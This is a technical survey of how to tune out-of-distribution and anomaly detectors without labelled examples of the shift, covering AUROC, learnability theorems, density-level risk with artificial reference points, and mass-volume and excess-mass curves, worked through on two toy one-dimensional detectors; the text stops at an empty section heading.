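# Choosing detector hyperparameters for out-of-distribution inputs without labelled shifts

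## Why a detector is hard to tune without examples of the shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares each new input with reference data and flags inputs that look unlike the reference data. Engineers often place one in front of another system. For example, a medical image classifier will return an answer for any image, even one from a hospital that contributed no training data, and a detector can hold that image back for a human to read. Factories use the same idea to find flawed parts, and banks use it to find fraudulent payments. The reference data come from ordinary operation, are all or mostly normal, and don't need labels. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the reference data, and this change of distribution is called the shift. Much of the relevant work goes by other names, such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection.

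Most detectors compute an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A simple example of a score is the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference points. To use this score, someone has to choose k and decide whether to measure distance on the raw measurements or on the activations at a particular layer of a neural network. Choices like these, made before the detector is fitted, are its hyperparameters.

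Changing k alone can change which inputs a detector flags. Suppose the reference data are the five numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and two new inputs arrive, 1.5 and 10.5. With k = 1, both score 0.5. With k = 2, the input 1.5 still scores 0.5, but 10.5 scores 7.5, its distance from 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the 10 came from, which can't be determined from the five numbers alone. If a faulty sensor produced it, k = 2 is better because it stops that error from making 10.5 look ordinary. If the 10 belongs to a rare but legitimate kind of input, k = 2 will cause a false alarm for almost every new input of that kind.

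Setting the threshold takes less guesswork, at least for controlling false alarms. An engineer who sets it at the 95th percentile of scores on fresh normal inputs can expect alarms on about 5% of later normal inputs. The engineer still doesn't know what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch, or what share of alarms will be genuine, which depends on how rare shifts are.

### Measuring a detector

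To measure a detector, researchers use a labelled shift, a set of inputs known to be out of distribution (OOD). At each possible threshold, they record the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm (the detection rate) and the share of normal inputs that do (the false-positive rate). Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than OOD ones. Since the AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, researchers can use it to see how the hyperparameters affect the ranking alone.

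A second common measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at the threshold where 95% of the OOD inputs raise an alarm. Part of the image literature instead takes the normal inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the normal ones. The two numbers generally differ, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses.

Neither measure can be computed without labelled examples of the shift. In ordinary supervised learning, an engineer tries several settings and keeps the one that does best on a labelled validation set. Doing the same here would require a sample of the shifted inputs, and nobody knows yet what those will be.

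### How much the settings matter

The lack of labelled examples matters because a detector's performance can depend heavily on its settings. Yoo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DSV*, studied a self-supervised image detector, which makes its own flawed examples by altering normal images. One alteration, called CutOut, blacks out a random patch. A network learns to tell the altered images from the originals, and the detector scores new images using the features the network has learned. Yoo and colleagues tried 17 patch sizes, from 0.001% to 64% of the image. On the carpet images of MVTec AD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, the AUROC ranged from 0.242 to 0.815. At the bottom of that range, the detector rates a flawed carpet as more normal than a sound one about three times in four. The best patch size also differed between products and between ways of altering the image, so a value that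 works for one inspection line is a poor guide to the next. Carpet is an extreme case, and the mean AUROC with CutOut over all 21 inspection tasks in the study was 0.739.

Even the nearest-neighbour detector, whose only tuned setting is k, can be hard to tune without examples of the shift. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose k in two ways, using either images of pure Gaussian noise or training images with small adversarial perturbations. They applied the detector to the features of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. On photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, the k chosen with noise gave an AUROC of 0.638, while the k chosen with perturbed images gave 0.864. On pictures of textures, the difference was much smaller, at 0.953 against 0.971. With a smaller network, MobileNet-V2,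 the two methods gave practically identical results on every test set, so the choice between them does not always matter. The tuning set can also change how different detectors rank against each other.

Older and simpler methods show the same sensitivity. *AutoUAD* (Dai and Fan, 2025) maps the AUROC of the one-class SVM, a kernel method that draws a boundary around most of the reference data, as two of its settings vary. On a small dataset of wines, the AUROC ranges from about chance to nearly perfect.

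### Two tasks under one name

Advice on tuning comes from two different tasks, and what helps in one can mislead in the other. In the transductive task, an analyst looks for suspected outliers in a finished dataset, so the detector scores the same points it was fitted on. In the inductive task, an engineer fits the detector on normal data to detect future anomalies.

The right k depends on whether the reference data already contain the anomalies. If a dataset of payments contains twenty nearly identical frauds, an analyst who uses k below 20 will miss them, because each fraud has nineteen others close to it. The distance to the kth nearest neighbour reaches an honest payment only when k is at least 20. If the reference data contain no fraud and the same twenty payments arrive later, each lies far from every reference point, so k = 1 catches them all.

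This difference also affects methods for choosing the settings. In a finished dataset that contains outliers, the highest scores may well belong to the outliers, so a selection method can be based on the gap between those scores and the rest. In clean reference data, the highest scores belong to slightly unusual normal points, and a gap may mean nothing. Dai and Fan therefore warn that selection methods from the first task may fail in the second. Yoo and colleagues take an intermediate approach, fitting their detectors on normal images but choosing settings with the unlabelled test set, which contains both normal and flawed items. An engineer who has to fix the settings before deployment does not have even unlabelled anomalies to use.

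### Two detectors and two shifts

A simple example shows why more reference data would not help. Each input is a single number x, and normal inputs follow N(0,1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Detector A scores an input by its distance from zero, |x|. Detector B scores it by x, so only large positive numbers look unusual. Choosing between A and B is a tuning problem with one hyperparameter that has two possible values.

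Suppose the OOD inputs follow N(3,1). Let X be a random normal input and Y a random OOD input. B ranks the pair correctly when Y > X. The difference Y − X is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 2, so B's AUROC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). A ranks the pair correctly when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and each is positive with probability 0.983, so A's AUROC is 0.983² + 0.017² ≈ 0.967. B is slightly better on AUROC and has a larger advantage on FPR95, 8.8% against 17.5%, because A also raises alarms in the left tail, where this shift puts almost no OOD inputs.

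If the OOD inputs follow N(−3,1) instead, A keeps its 0.967 by symmetry, while B falls to 0.017. To catch 95% of these inputs, B would have to flag almost every normal input too.

| Distribution of the OOD inputs | AUROC of A (distance from zero) | AUROC of B (x itself) |
|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| N(−3,1) | 0.967 | 0.017 |
| N(0,1) with all minus signs removed | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| N(0,0.01), tightly packed around zero | 0.063 | 0.5 |

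The reference data come from N(0,1) in both the first and second rows, so any statistic computed from them behaves the same way in both cases. A rule that uses these data to pick B before a shift to the right will therefore also pick B before a shift to the left, and this would be true even if we knew N(0,1) exactly.

A is the sensible choice for most purposes, but that judgement depends on which shifts are likely. AUROC against a mixture of shifts is the average of the AUROCs against each, weighted by their probabilities, so a person who gives probability q to N(3,1) and the rest to N(−3,1) should prefer B only if q exceeds 0.983. An engineer who watches a boiler for rising pressure and does not care about falling pressure could reasonably be that sure. A also fails when a sensor sticks near its usual value. The sensor then produces data like those in the last row, which A almost always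 scores as less anomalous than normal data.

The third row is an instance of a general result. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that if a detector gives different inputs the same score, it does no better than guessing, at any threshold, on some distribution other than the normal one. The proof constructs such a distribution by moving probability between inputs that share a score. Detector A gives 2 and −2 the same score, so moving all the probability from the negative numbers to their positive counterparts leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. A detector that reduces an image of many thousand pixels to one number gives a great many images the same score. The theorem does not apply to B, which gives every number a different score, but the second row of the table shows that this helps it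 little.

A better model of the normal data does not remove the difficulty either. A ranks inputs exactly as the true density of N(0,1) does, yet B still beats it on N(3,1). Zhang and colleagues explain why this can happen whenever normal and OOD inputs overlap. The most powerful score against a particular shift is the ratio of the shifted density to the normal density, so a model that gets the normal density wrong can outperform the true density if its errors happen to help against that shift. This ratio increases with x for N(3,1), which makes B the best possible detector for that shift, but it decreases with x for N(−3,1), which makes B the worst possible detector there.

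### When detection is learnable

Two toy detectors are little evidence of what a better algorithm could achieve. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) treats the question more generally. It defines a domain as a distribution of normal inputs and an OOD distribution, mixed in unknown proportion. An algorithm receives n examples of normal inputs only and must return a rule for flagging OOD inputs (and for classifying the normal ones, if they have classes). Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that the available rules allow as n grows, with a single bound on the gap that holds for every domain in the collection and shrinks to zero.

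Fang and colleagues prove that, over the collection of all domains, detection is not learnable for any family of rules that distinguishes normal from OOD inputs in more than one way. The obstacle is overlap between normal and OOD inputs. If α is the share of OOD inputs, the error of a fixed rule is (1 − α) times its error on normal inputs plus α times its error on OOD inputs, which is a straight line as α varies. An algorithm that has seen only normal data must choose a rule without knowing α, so its error follows such a line. The lowest attainable error may not, because the best rule changes with α. In the earlier example of N(0,1) and N(3,1), the lowest error is zero when all inputs are normal, since a rule can flag nothing, and zero when all are OOD, since a rule can flag everything. A straight line that matches it at both ends must be zero throughout, but when the two kinds are equally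 common, even the best cut, at x = 1.5, gets 6.7% of the inputs wrong.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the supports are disjoint, meaning that the region where normal inputs can fall shares no point with the region where OOD inputs can fall. Under mild conditions, detection is still not learnable if the VC dimension of the family of rules, a measure of how many different distinctions the rules can draw, is finite. In supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is what normally makes learning possible. When the supports are disjoint, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has no practical use.

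If the collection contains only finitely many normal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each normal distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best both on the normal inputs and against every OOD distribution that may accompany them. This means the possible shifts must not require different detectors. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect an algorithm that works everywhere.

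These theorems concern the error at a fixed threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the longer journal version, extends them to AUROC. If two candidate scores rank even one pair of inputs in opposite orders, learnability over all domains is impossible. A and B do this, since A ranks −3 as more unusual than 0 and B ranks it as less unusual. Learnability requires the shortfall to vanish, so even a small permanent loss rules it out. Always choosing A when the shift is to 3 or −3 loses at most 0.016 of AUROC, which most engineers could accept. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but how much a given method loses on the shifts that occur in practice has to be measured.

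Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for plausible assumptions that would make detection learnable. They also relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples an algorithm needs may differ from domain to domain. Even under this definition, and with no limit on the family of rules, disjoint supports do not guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection does become learnable in the relaxed sense if OOD inputs always lie more than some fixed distance τ from the region of normal inputs. If that region also has a bounded diameter, one sample size is enough for all domains. The same two results hold if the distance requirement is replaced by disjoint supports and a limit on how abruptly the density of either the normal or the OOD inputs can change.

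The algorithm behind the result for the gap accepts an input as normal only if no domain consistent with the reference data could have produced that input as OOD. Under the gap assumption, it accepts everything within τ of some reference point and flags the rest, which makes it the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ. The proof thus justifies a familiar detector and determines both of its hyperparameters, but only if τ, a property of the shift, is already known. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties of this sort. That is plausible, though they do not test it.

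### What to ask of a method

Every method for choosing a detector's hyperparameters without labelled examples of the shift has to assume something about the shift. The first step is to identify that assumption, which the method's developers do not always state. Methods also differ in the data they need. Some need only the reference data, while others need class labels, an unlabelled batch that already contains anomalies, or older datasets with labelled anomalies.

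Dai and Fan separate choosing hyperparameters within one algorithm from choosing between algorithms, and this distinction also matters. A nearest-neighbour distance and a log density have different units, so a criterion that works on raw scores may be able to compare two values of k for a nearest-neighbour detector but be useless for comparing that detector with a density model.

In a fair test of the method, researchers choose the setting without the labels, then use them to compare its AUROC with that of the default and of a random pick. They should include some shifts that violate the method's assumption, because a criterion that favours B will look excellent if every test shift goes to the right.

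## Density levels: tuning as classification against a reference distribution

People often assume that unseen shifts fall where normal data are sparse. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, used this assumption to define a score that engineers can compute without labels to compare detector settings.

A region is sparse only relative to some standard of comparison. Let Q be the distribution that produces the reference data. The engineer picks a second distribution μ, the reference measure, that a computer can sample as many times as needed. The density h(x) is the ratio of how often inputs near x occur under Q to how often they occur under μ. If μ is uniform over a box, h is the ordinary probability density multiplied by the volume of the box. An input counts as anomalous if h(x) is at or below a chosen level ρ. The region where h exceeds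 ρ is the density level set, and an ideal detector accepts exactly that region.

The natural measure of a detector's error is the probability, under μ, of the region where the detector and the level set disagree. Nobody can compute it because the level set is unknown. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method that estimates it from a sample with guaranteed accuracy, and they believe none can exist. They use a classification error instead.

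### The risk and its minimiser

Mix inputs from Q, labelled normal, with inputs from μ, labelled anomalous, in the proportion 1 to ρ. A detector makes an error when it flags an input from Q or accepts one from μ. The probability of an error is called the risk:

R = [ Q(flagged) + ρ · μ(accepted) ] / (1 + ρ)

The level set minimises this risk. To see why, consider a small region to which μ gives probability m and in which h is nearly constant. Q gives the region probability hm. Flagging the region adds hm/(1 + ρ) to the risk, while accepting it adds ρm/(1 + ρ), so accepting adds less risk exactly when h > ρ. Choosing the lower-risk option in every region therefore means accepting the level set.

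The wrong choice adds |h − ρ|m/(1 + ρ) to the risk, so mistakes near the edge of the level set increase the risk less than mistakes where h is far from ρ. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the minimum risk if and only if its disagreement with the level set shrinks to zero, provided that the points where h equals ρ have zero probability under μ. The disagreement can shrink slowly if h stays close to ρ over a large region.

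Both terms of the risk are proportions, so the engineer can estimate them from data. The engineer fits a detector on part of the reference data, then records the share of held-out reference data it flags and the share of points drawn from μ it accepts. With 500 held-out points, the estimate of a 10% false-positive rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The engineer then tunes the detector as in supervised learning, using this validation risk in place of a labelled score, and measures the selected detector on a third set of points.

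The same idea can also be used to train a detector. Steinwart and colleagues fit an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) to separate the reference data from points drawn from μ, with the two kinds of error weighted as in R. They prove that with suitable kernels and a suitable regularisation schedule, the SVM's risk converges to the minimum as the sample sizes grow, whatever the density h. People had long trained classifiers on artificial anomalies, and this result justifies the practice if the artificial points come from μ and the weights match ρ.

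### The risk of detectors A and B

Detector A from the previous section scores an input by |x| and detector B scores it by x, with reference data from N(0,1). Let μ be uniform on [−4, 4], which contains all but 0.006% of the reference distribution. If both thresholds are set so that each detector accepts 90% of normal inputs, A flags |x| > 1.645 and B flags x > 1.282.

Since μ has density 1/8 on this interval, h(x) is eight times the density of N(0,1). At A's cut-off it equals 0.825. With ρ = 0.825, A accepts exactly the level set. It also accepts 41.1% of the points from μ, because its accepted interval has length 3.29 out of 8. B accepts everything from −4 to 1.282, which is 66.0% of μ. The risks are

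A: (0.1 + 0.825 × 0.411) / 1.825 ≈ 0.241

B: (0.1 + 0.825 × 0.660) / 1.825 ≈ 0.353

About 94% of the difference comes from inputs below −1.645, which B accepts although h is low there. Both detectors flag 10% of normal inputs, so A has the lower risk at every positive level ρ.

A has the lower risk because μ puts as many points on the left as on the right, which amounts to assuming that shifts are equally likely in either direction. A version of A that also accepted every input below −4 or above 4 would have practically the same risk, because μ puts no points there. The box therefore has to extend as far as the shifts might.

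### Choosing the level

A level is meaningful only relative to its reference measure. If the interval doubles to [−8, 8], h doubles throughout the original interval, and the level set at 0.825 expands to contain 95.7% of normal inputs. It is easier to start from the share of normal inputs that the detector should accept. With the original interval, shares of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to levels of 0.825, 0.468 and 0.116.

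With real data, h is unknown, but the engineer does not need it if every candidate setting has a threshold that accepts the same share of held-out data. The candidates then differ only in μ(accepted), and the one with the smallest value is best at any ρ. Repeating the comparison for many shares leads to the mass-volume curves of the next section.

The level can also be chosen from how common shifts are. If the reference data are clean and shifted inputs follow μ, the detector that makes the fewest errors accepts x when h(x) exceeds the ratio of shifted to normal inputs. A level of 0.825 would suit a stream in which 45% of inputs are shifted. If only 1% are shifted, the level falls to 0.0101, the cut-off moves out to |x| = 3.39, and the detector flags just 0.07% of normal inputs. Steinwart and colleagues show that if the reference data contain anomalies in the same proportion as the future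 stream, the right level is twice that proportion.

Thresholds and the density level have to be set together, because a wrong level can change which detector is chosen as well as shift the threshold. Suppose an engineer keeps the cut-offs that flag 10% of normal inputs but computes the risk with ρ = 0.1. Detector A's risk is 0.128 and B's is 0.151, but a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.091, so the engineer would pick a detector that never raises an alarm. A's best cut-off at this level is 2.63, which gives a risk of only 0.068.

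The level also determines whether the selected detector accepts small groups of normal inputs. Suppose 2% of the reference data form a cluster that fills 5% of the box, so h is 0.4 there. A nearest-neighbour detector with small k may accept the cluster, while one with large k flags it. If the two agree elsewhere, the small k has the lower risk when ρ is below 0.4, and the large k does when ρ is above it. The risk can therefore determine k only after the engineer has decided, by choosing ρ, how sparse a legitimate group may be.

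The one-class SVM has the hyperparameter ν in place of ρ. ν is an upper limit on the share of training points left outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that become support vectors, the points that determine the boundary. Because ν is a share of the data and ρ is a density, no fixed formula converts one into the other, so Steinwart and colleagues search for the ν and kernel scale that give the lowest validation risk at each ρ.

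Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017), in *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection*, weight the two kinds of error by 1/(1 − ν) and 1/ν, which implies the formula (1 − ν)/ν for the level, or 9 when ν is 0.1. In the example of A and B, h never exceeds 3.2, so a detector that flags everything would have the lowest risk at that level. Burnaev and colleagues illustrate their method on a five-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians inside a much larger box, where h peaks at about 500 and a level of 9 is reasonable.

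### Experiments with the risk

Steinwart and colleagues compared four detectors: their own support vector machine, the one-class SVM, a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. They chose the hyperparameters of all four by validation risk, with μ uniform over a box. (They also tried a kernel density estimator, but left out its results because it did substantially worse every time.)

Two of the three datasets were synthetic, with ten features that were each an average of two to five uniform random numbers. In the second, half the points were moved one unit along one axis to make two clusters. Each detector had 1,000 points from Q and 2,000 from μ for training, 500 and 2,000 for validation, and 100,000 of each for testing. The density level ranged from 0.01 to 100. The Gaussian methods did best, as expected on nearly Gaussian data, and the new support vector machine came next at most levels.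 The one-class SVM was clearly worse than the others at low levels, especially with two clusters.

The third dataset had 11,664 hourly records of one computer's outgoing network traffic over 16 months, each with twelve features, such as the number of sessions and the average bytes per packet. The new support vector machine and the mixture of Gaussians had nearly identical risks at all but one level, and both did much better than the other two detectors at nearly all levels.

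These experiments show that the risk can be estimated and minimised on samples of ordinary size. They provide little evidence of how well the detectors catch attacks, because the data contained no labelled attacks and the detectors were scored on the same risk used to tune them. The comparison may also be unfair to the one-class SVM, which does not use μ when it is fitted, as Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that a detector can have nearly the lowest possible risk against μ and still do badly on real anomalies if those are not distributed like μ.

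Burnaev and colleagues ran a broader test, using the risk to choose the kernel scale of support vector data description (SVDD), which with a Gaussian kernel is equivalent to the one-class SVM. They built 96 datasets from classification problems by treating one class as normal and adding anomalies equal to 5%, 10% or 15% of its size. Choosing the scale with the risk worked better than two rules based on the kernel matrix and the number of support vectors. A variant of the risk that replaced the training points in the first term with points interpolated between them did slightly better.

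However, the added anomalies were uniform over a box, matching the assumption behind the risk. In a separate synthetic check, Burnaev and colleagues drew the anomalies from a broad Gaussian and found that uniform points were still useful for choosing the scale. A broad Gaussian also surrounds the normal data, so this departs only mildly from the assumption.

### Uniform object generation

A practical version of this method predates the theory. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) chose both the kernel scale and ν for SVDD by minimising a weighted sum of the share of training points that became support vectors and the share of artificial uniform points that the detector accepted. The first share estimates how often the detector rejects normal inputs, without requiring held-out data. They weighted the two shares equally, which corresponds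 to ρ = 1.

They drew the artificial points from a sphere fitted around the data, since a box wastes many points in its corners. To draw a point uniformly from a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1, one can take a random direction from a Gaussian and set the distance from the centre to U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. The sphere is then scaled and moved to fit the data.

Unlike the network experiment, their test on image textures had real outliers with known labels. A detector trained on 400 patches of one texture had to recognise it in an image that also contained another. On the first image, with the patches reduced to 12 features, the automatic choice rejected 6.5% of the target texture and accepted 15.6% of the other, an average error of 11.1%. The average errors for twelve manual settings ranged from 9.0% to 27.6%, so the automatic choice came close to the best of them without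 using labels. When the artificial points were drawn from a box, the detector accepted 50.7% of the other texture. Almost none of those points fell inside its boundary, so there was little to gain by tightening it.

With 35 features, the average error of the automatic choice rose to 21.5%, compared with 8.5% for the best manual setting. This was an early sign that uniform sampling works poorly in high dimensions. The weights mattered much less than the number of features. On the 12-feature version of the first image, both error rates changed little as the implied level went from about 0.11 to 9.

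On the third image the method failed, and the detector accepted 98.9% of the other texture. The target texture looked like straw, and the other looked like shorter pieces of similar straw, with features that fell inside the target region. Detector A misses a stuck sensor for the same reason. Uniform reference points give no reason to exclude a region in the middle of the normal data. Tax and Duin note that only real outliers could have revealed the problem.

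### Changing the coordinates

The main objection to density levels is that they depend on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose x in the example of A and B is the logarithm of a boiler's pressure, and an engineer switches to the pressure itself, eˣ. The readings contain the same information, and each detector flags the same ones as before. But if the engineer makes μ uniform over pressure, from e⁻⁴ to e⁴, A accepts 9.1% of μ and B accepts 6.6%, and B now has the lower risk at every level.

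This happens because equal steps in pressure are closer together at high values of x on the original scale. As a result, 98% of the new reference points lie above x = 0, so the engineer has in effect assumed that the pressure will rise.

| Reference measure | Share of μ that A accepts | Share of μ that B accepts | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in x, from −4 to 4 | 41.1% | 66.0% | A |
| Uniform in eˣ, from e⁻⁴ to e⁴ | 9.1% | 6.6% | B |
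| Uniform in Φ(x), from 0 to 1 | 90% | 90% | equal |
| N(3,1) | 8.8% | 4.3% | B |
| N(−3,1) | 8.8% | almost 100% | A |

In the third row, the cumulative distribution function Φ maps the reference data to a uniform distribution. No input then lies in a sparser region than any other, so the risk cannot distinguish between the detectors.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalize the objection. They propose that, given unlimited data, an invertible change in how an object is recorded should not affect whether a detector flags it. Density violates this principle because it falls wherever a transformation spreads points apart and rises wherever it pushes them together. They prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some continuous invertible transformation makes the density follow that ranking. Requiring the transformed data to have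 a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a transformation can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

One of their examples is an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black and about one in a thousand white. The white pixels stand out to any viewer, but they span such a narrow range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones. A perfect density model would flag only an even rarer shade of dark grey.

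Few engineers would use the contorted transformations in the proofs, but many take logarithms or transform the data with a neural network. If two layers of a network are compared by drawing uniform points separately in each layer's feature space, the two risks refer to different reference measures and the comparison means little. It is sounder to draw one set of reference inputs, pass it through the network, and count how many the detector accepts at each layer. The Gaussian noise images that Mondal and colleagues used to tune k are reference inputs of this kind.

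This procedure works because the objection applies only when the engineer chooses a new uniform distribution in each set of coordinates. If the engineer draws x uniformly from [−4, 4] and converts every draw to pressure, the risks remain 0.241 and 0.353, because the density of Q relative to μ does not change when both undergo the same transformation. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, and point out that using them requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Steinwart and colleagues had already treated the choice of μ and ρ as the user's definition of an anomaly for each application.

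### Choosing the reference on purpose

An engineer who expects the pressure to rise can set μ to N(3,1), which gives B the lower risk. But if the pressure falls and inputs come from N(−3,1) instead, B misses almost all of them.

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger with blood pressure in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. If the only known patients have high blood pressure and μ matches their distribution, a person with very low blood pressure counts as normal. Such a reading is rare among healthy people but rarer still among the known patients, so h is large. Mixing uniform points with the known anomalies prevents this by keeping μ from falling close to zero anywhere in the box.

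Let μ be a mixture of N(3, 1), with weight w, and the uniform distribution on [−4, 4], with weight 1 − w. If A and B both still accept 90% of normal inputs, B has the lower risk only when w exceeds about 0.85. At w = 0.5, A accepts 24.9% of inputs drawn from μ and B accepts 35.2%, so moderately expecting pressure to rise does not justify ignoring a fall.

Lau and colleagues use the mixture to train classifiers and report that adding uniform points improved detection on five real datasets. Their method needs some labelled anomalies. An engineer without any could substitute a simulated fault or an informed guess for the known part of μ, then use the resulting risk to choose hyperparameters.

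## Mass-volume and excess-mass curves

The density-level risk compares detectors at one level ρ, which the engineer has to choose. Mass-volume (MV) and excess-mass (EM) curves extend the comparison to a range of levels. Both measure how much space a detector has to accept to include most normal inputs. A detector that needs less space does better, on the assumption that unseen shifts are equally likely to fall anywhere.

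### The two curves

Mass here means probability under Q, the distribution of the reference data. Volume means length in one dimension, area in two, and so on. At threshold u, a detector with anomaly score s accepts the region where s ≤ u. For each mass α, the MV curve gives the volume of the smallest such region that holds at least that mass:

MV(α) = min over u of volume(s ≤ u), subject to Q(s ≤ u) ≥ α

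A lower curve is better. The EM curve instead puts a price t on each unit of volume and gives the most mass, net of that price, that any of the detector's regions can hold:

EM(t) = max over u of [ Q(s ≤ u) − t · volume(s ≤ u) ]

A higher curve is better. The EM curve starts at 1, where volume is free, and reaches zero once the price exceeds the highest density of the data. (The papers discussed below give higher scores to more normal inputs, so their inequalities point the other way.)

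Detectors A and B score an input by |x| and by x. With inputs again limited to [−4, 4], their MV curves include these values:

| Mass | Length A needs | Length B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 5.28 |
| 95% | 3.92 | 5.64 |
| 99% | 5.15 | 6.33 |

B's lengths depend on where the interval ends. On the whole line, B's region would extend to minus infinity and have infinite volume at every mass.

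On the EM curve, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of length, A's best region runs from −1.66 to 1.66. This region holds 90.4% of the data and has a penalty of 0.333, which leaves 0.571. B's best region also ends at 1.66 but starts at −4, and the larger penalty leaves 0.386. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit, the values are close, at 0.939 for A and 0.930 for B, because the extra length in B's region now adds little to its penalty.

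The EM curve contains the same information as the density-level risk R. If volume means the share of the box that a detector accepts, the detector's excess mass with a weight of ρ on volume is 1 − (1 + ρ)R, so the threshold that maximises excess mass also minimises R. For A at ρ = 0.825, the excess mass is about 0.56.

### Why the true density is optimal

Let f be the density of the reference data, and let L be the region where f ≥ q, with q chosen so that L holds mass α. Let G be any other region of the same mass. The part of L outside G then holds as much mass as the part of G outside L. The density is at least q in the first part and below q in the second, so the second part has at least as much volume. Therefore G has at least as much volume as L.

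The earlier argument also covers the EM curve, because the level set minimises R and so has the highest excess mass at each penalty per unit volume. *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, 2015) also proves this directly.

A detector that scores inputs by −f therefore has the lowest possible MV curve and the highest possible EM curve. A detector that scores by −log f has the same two curves, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores keeps the inputs in the same order. The accepted regions stay the same and only their thresholds change. Detector A ranks inputs exactly as the density of N(0,1) does, so its column in the table is the optimal curve. Clémençon and Thomas (2018), in *Mass volume curves and anomaly ranking*, give the formula for this curve as 2Φ⁻¹((1 + α)/2).

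Only the order of the scores matters, so an engineer can use these curves to compare a nearest-neighbour distance with a log density. But rescaling the inputs changes the volumes and can reverse the choice between A and B, as it does for the density-level risk.

Tuning for a low MV curve also differs from tuning for an accurate density estimate. Clémençon and Thomas compare two estimates of a bell-shaped density on [0, 1]: the true density shifted sideways by 0.05, and the true density plus a constant greater than 2. The shifted estimate has a much smaller squared error, but only the estimate with the added constant ranks every input in the interval correctly and so has the optimal MV curve.

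### From a curve to a number

An engineer can choose a detector whose curve is better everywhere, but has to decide which part of the curves matters when they cross. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, uses the area under the MV curve between masses 0.9 and 0.999, since a detector in use normally accepts most inputs. This area is 0.405 for A and 0.568 for B, which gives average lengths of 4.10 and 5.74 over that range.

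Goix stops short of a mass of 1 because the volume can grow without limit as the mass approaches 1. For N(0,1) on the whole real line, the shortest region containing 99.9% of the mass has length 6.6, and the length rises to 7.8 at 99.99% and 9.8 at 99.9999%. The area under the mass-volume curve up to a mass of 1 is still finite for a Gaussian, but it is infinite for a distribution with tails as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's.

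The EM curve never exceeds 1 and is zero when t, the penalty per unit volume, is above the highest density, so its area is finite even when the data have no bounds. Goix uses only low values of t, from zero up to the value at which the curve falls to 0.9. For A this upper limit is about 0.0175, and its best region there holds 98.8% of the data. The limit varies greatly between datasets, and the smallest in Goix's experiments were around 10⁻⁷.

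Dividing the area under the whole MV curve, from mass 0 to 1, by the volume of the box gives one minus the AUROC against uniform points from that box. The box has volume 8, so A's area of 1.60 gives an AUROC of 0.80 and B's area of 4 gives 0.5. As Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) point out in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, minimising this area is the same as maximising the AUROC against uniform artificial anomalies. Restricting the masses to 0.9 and above keeps the assumption that anomalies are uniform but limits the comparison to low false-positive rates.

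The shape of the scores alone cannot replace this calculation. Le (2018), in *Anomaly Detection using Machine Learning Methods*, plots the sorted scores of a one-class SVM on the banana dataset. The plot appears to have a natural threshold, but the labels show that no threshold separates the anomalies, because the detector ranked the inputs badly.

For most detectors, researchers can't calculate the volume of the accepted region exactly, so they estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw m points uniformly from a box of volume V around the data, count the share p that the detector accepts, and take pV as the volume. The standard error is V√(p(1 − p)/m). With 10,000 points, it is 0.04 for A at 90% mass. Thomas and colleagues advise using such estimates only for data with up to about ten features.

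### What the theorems cover

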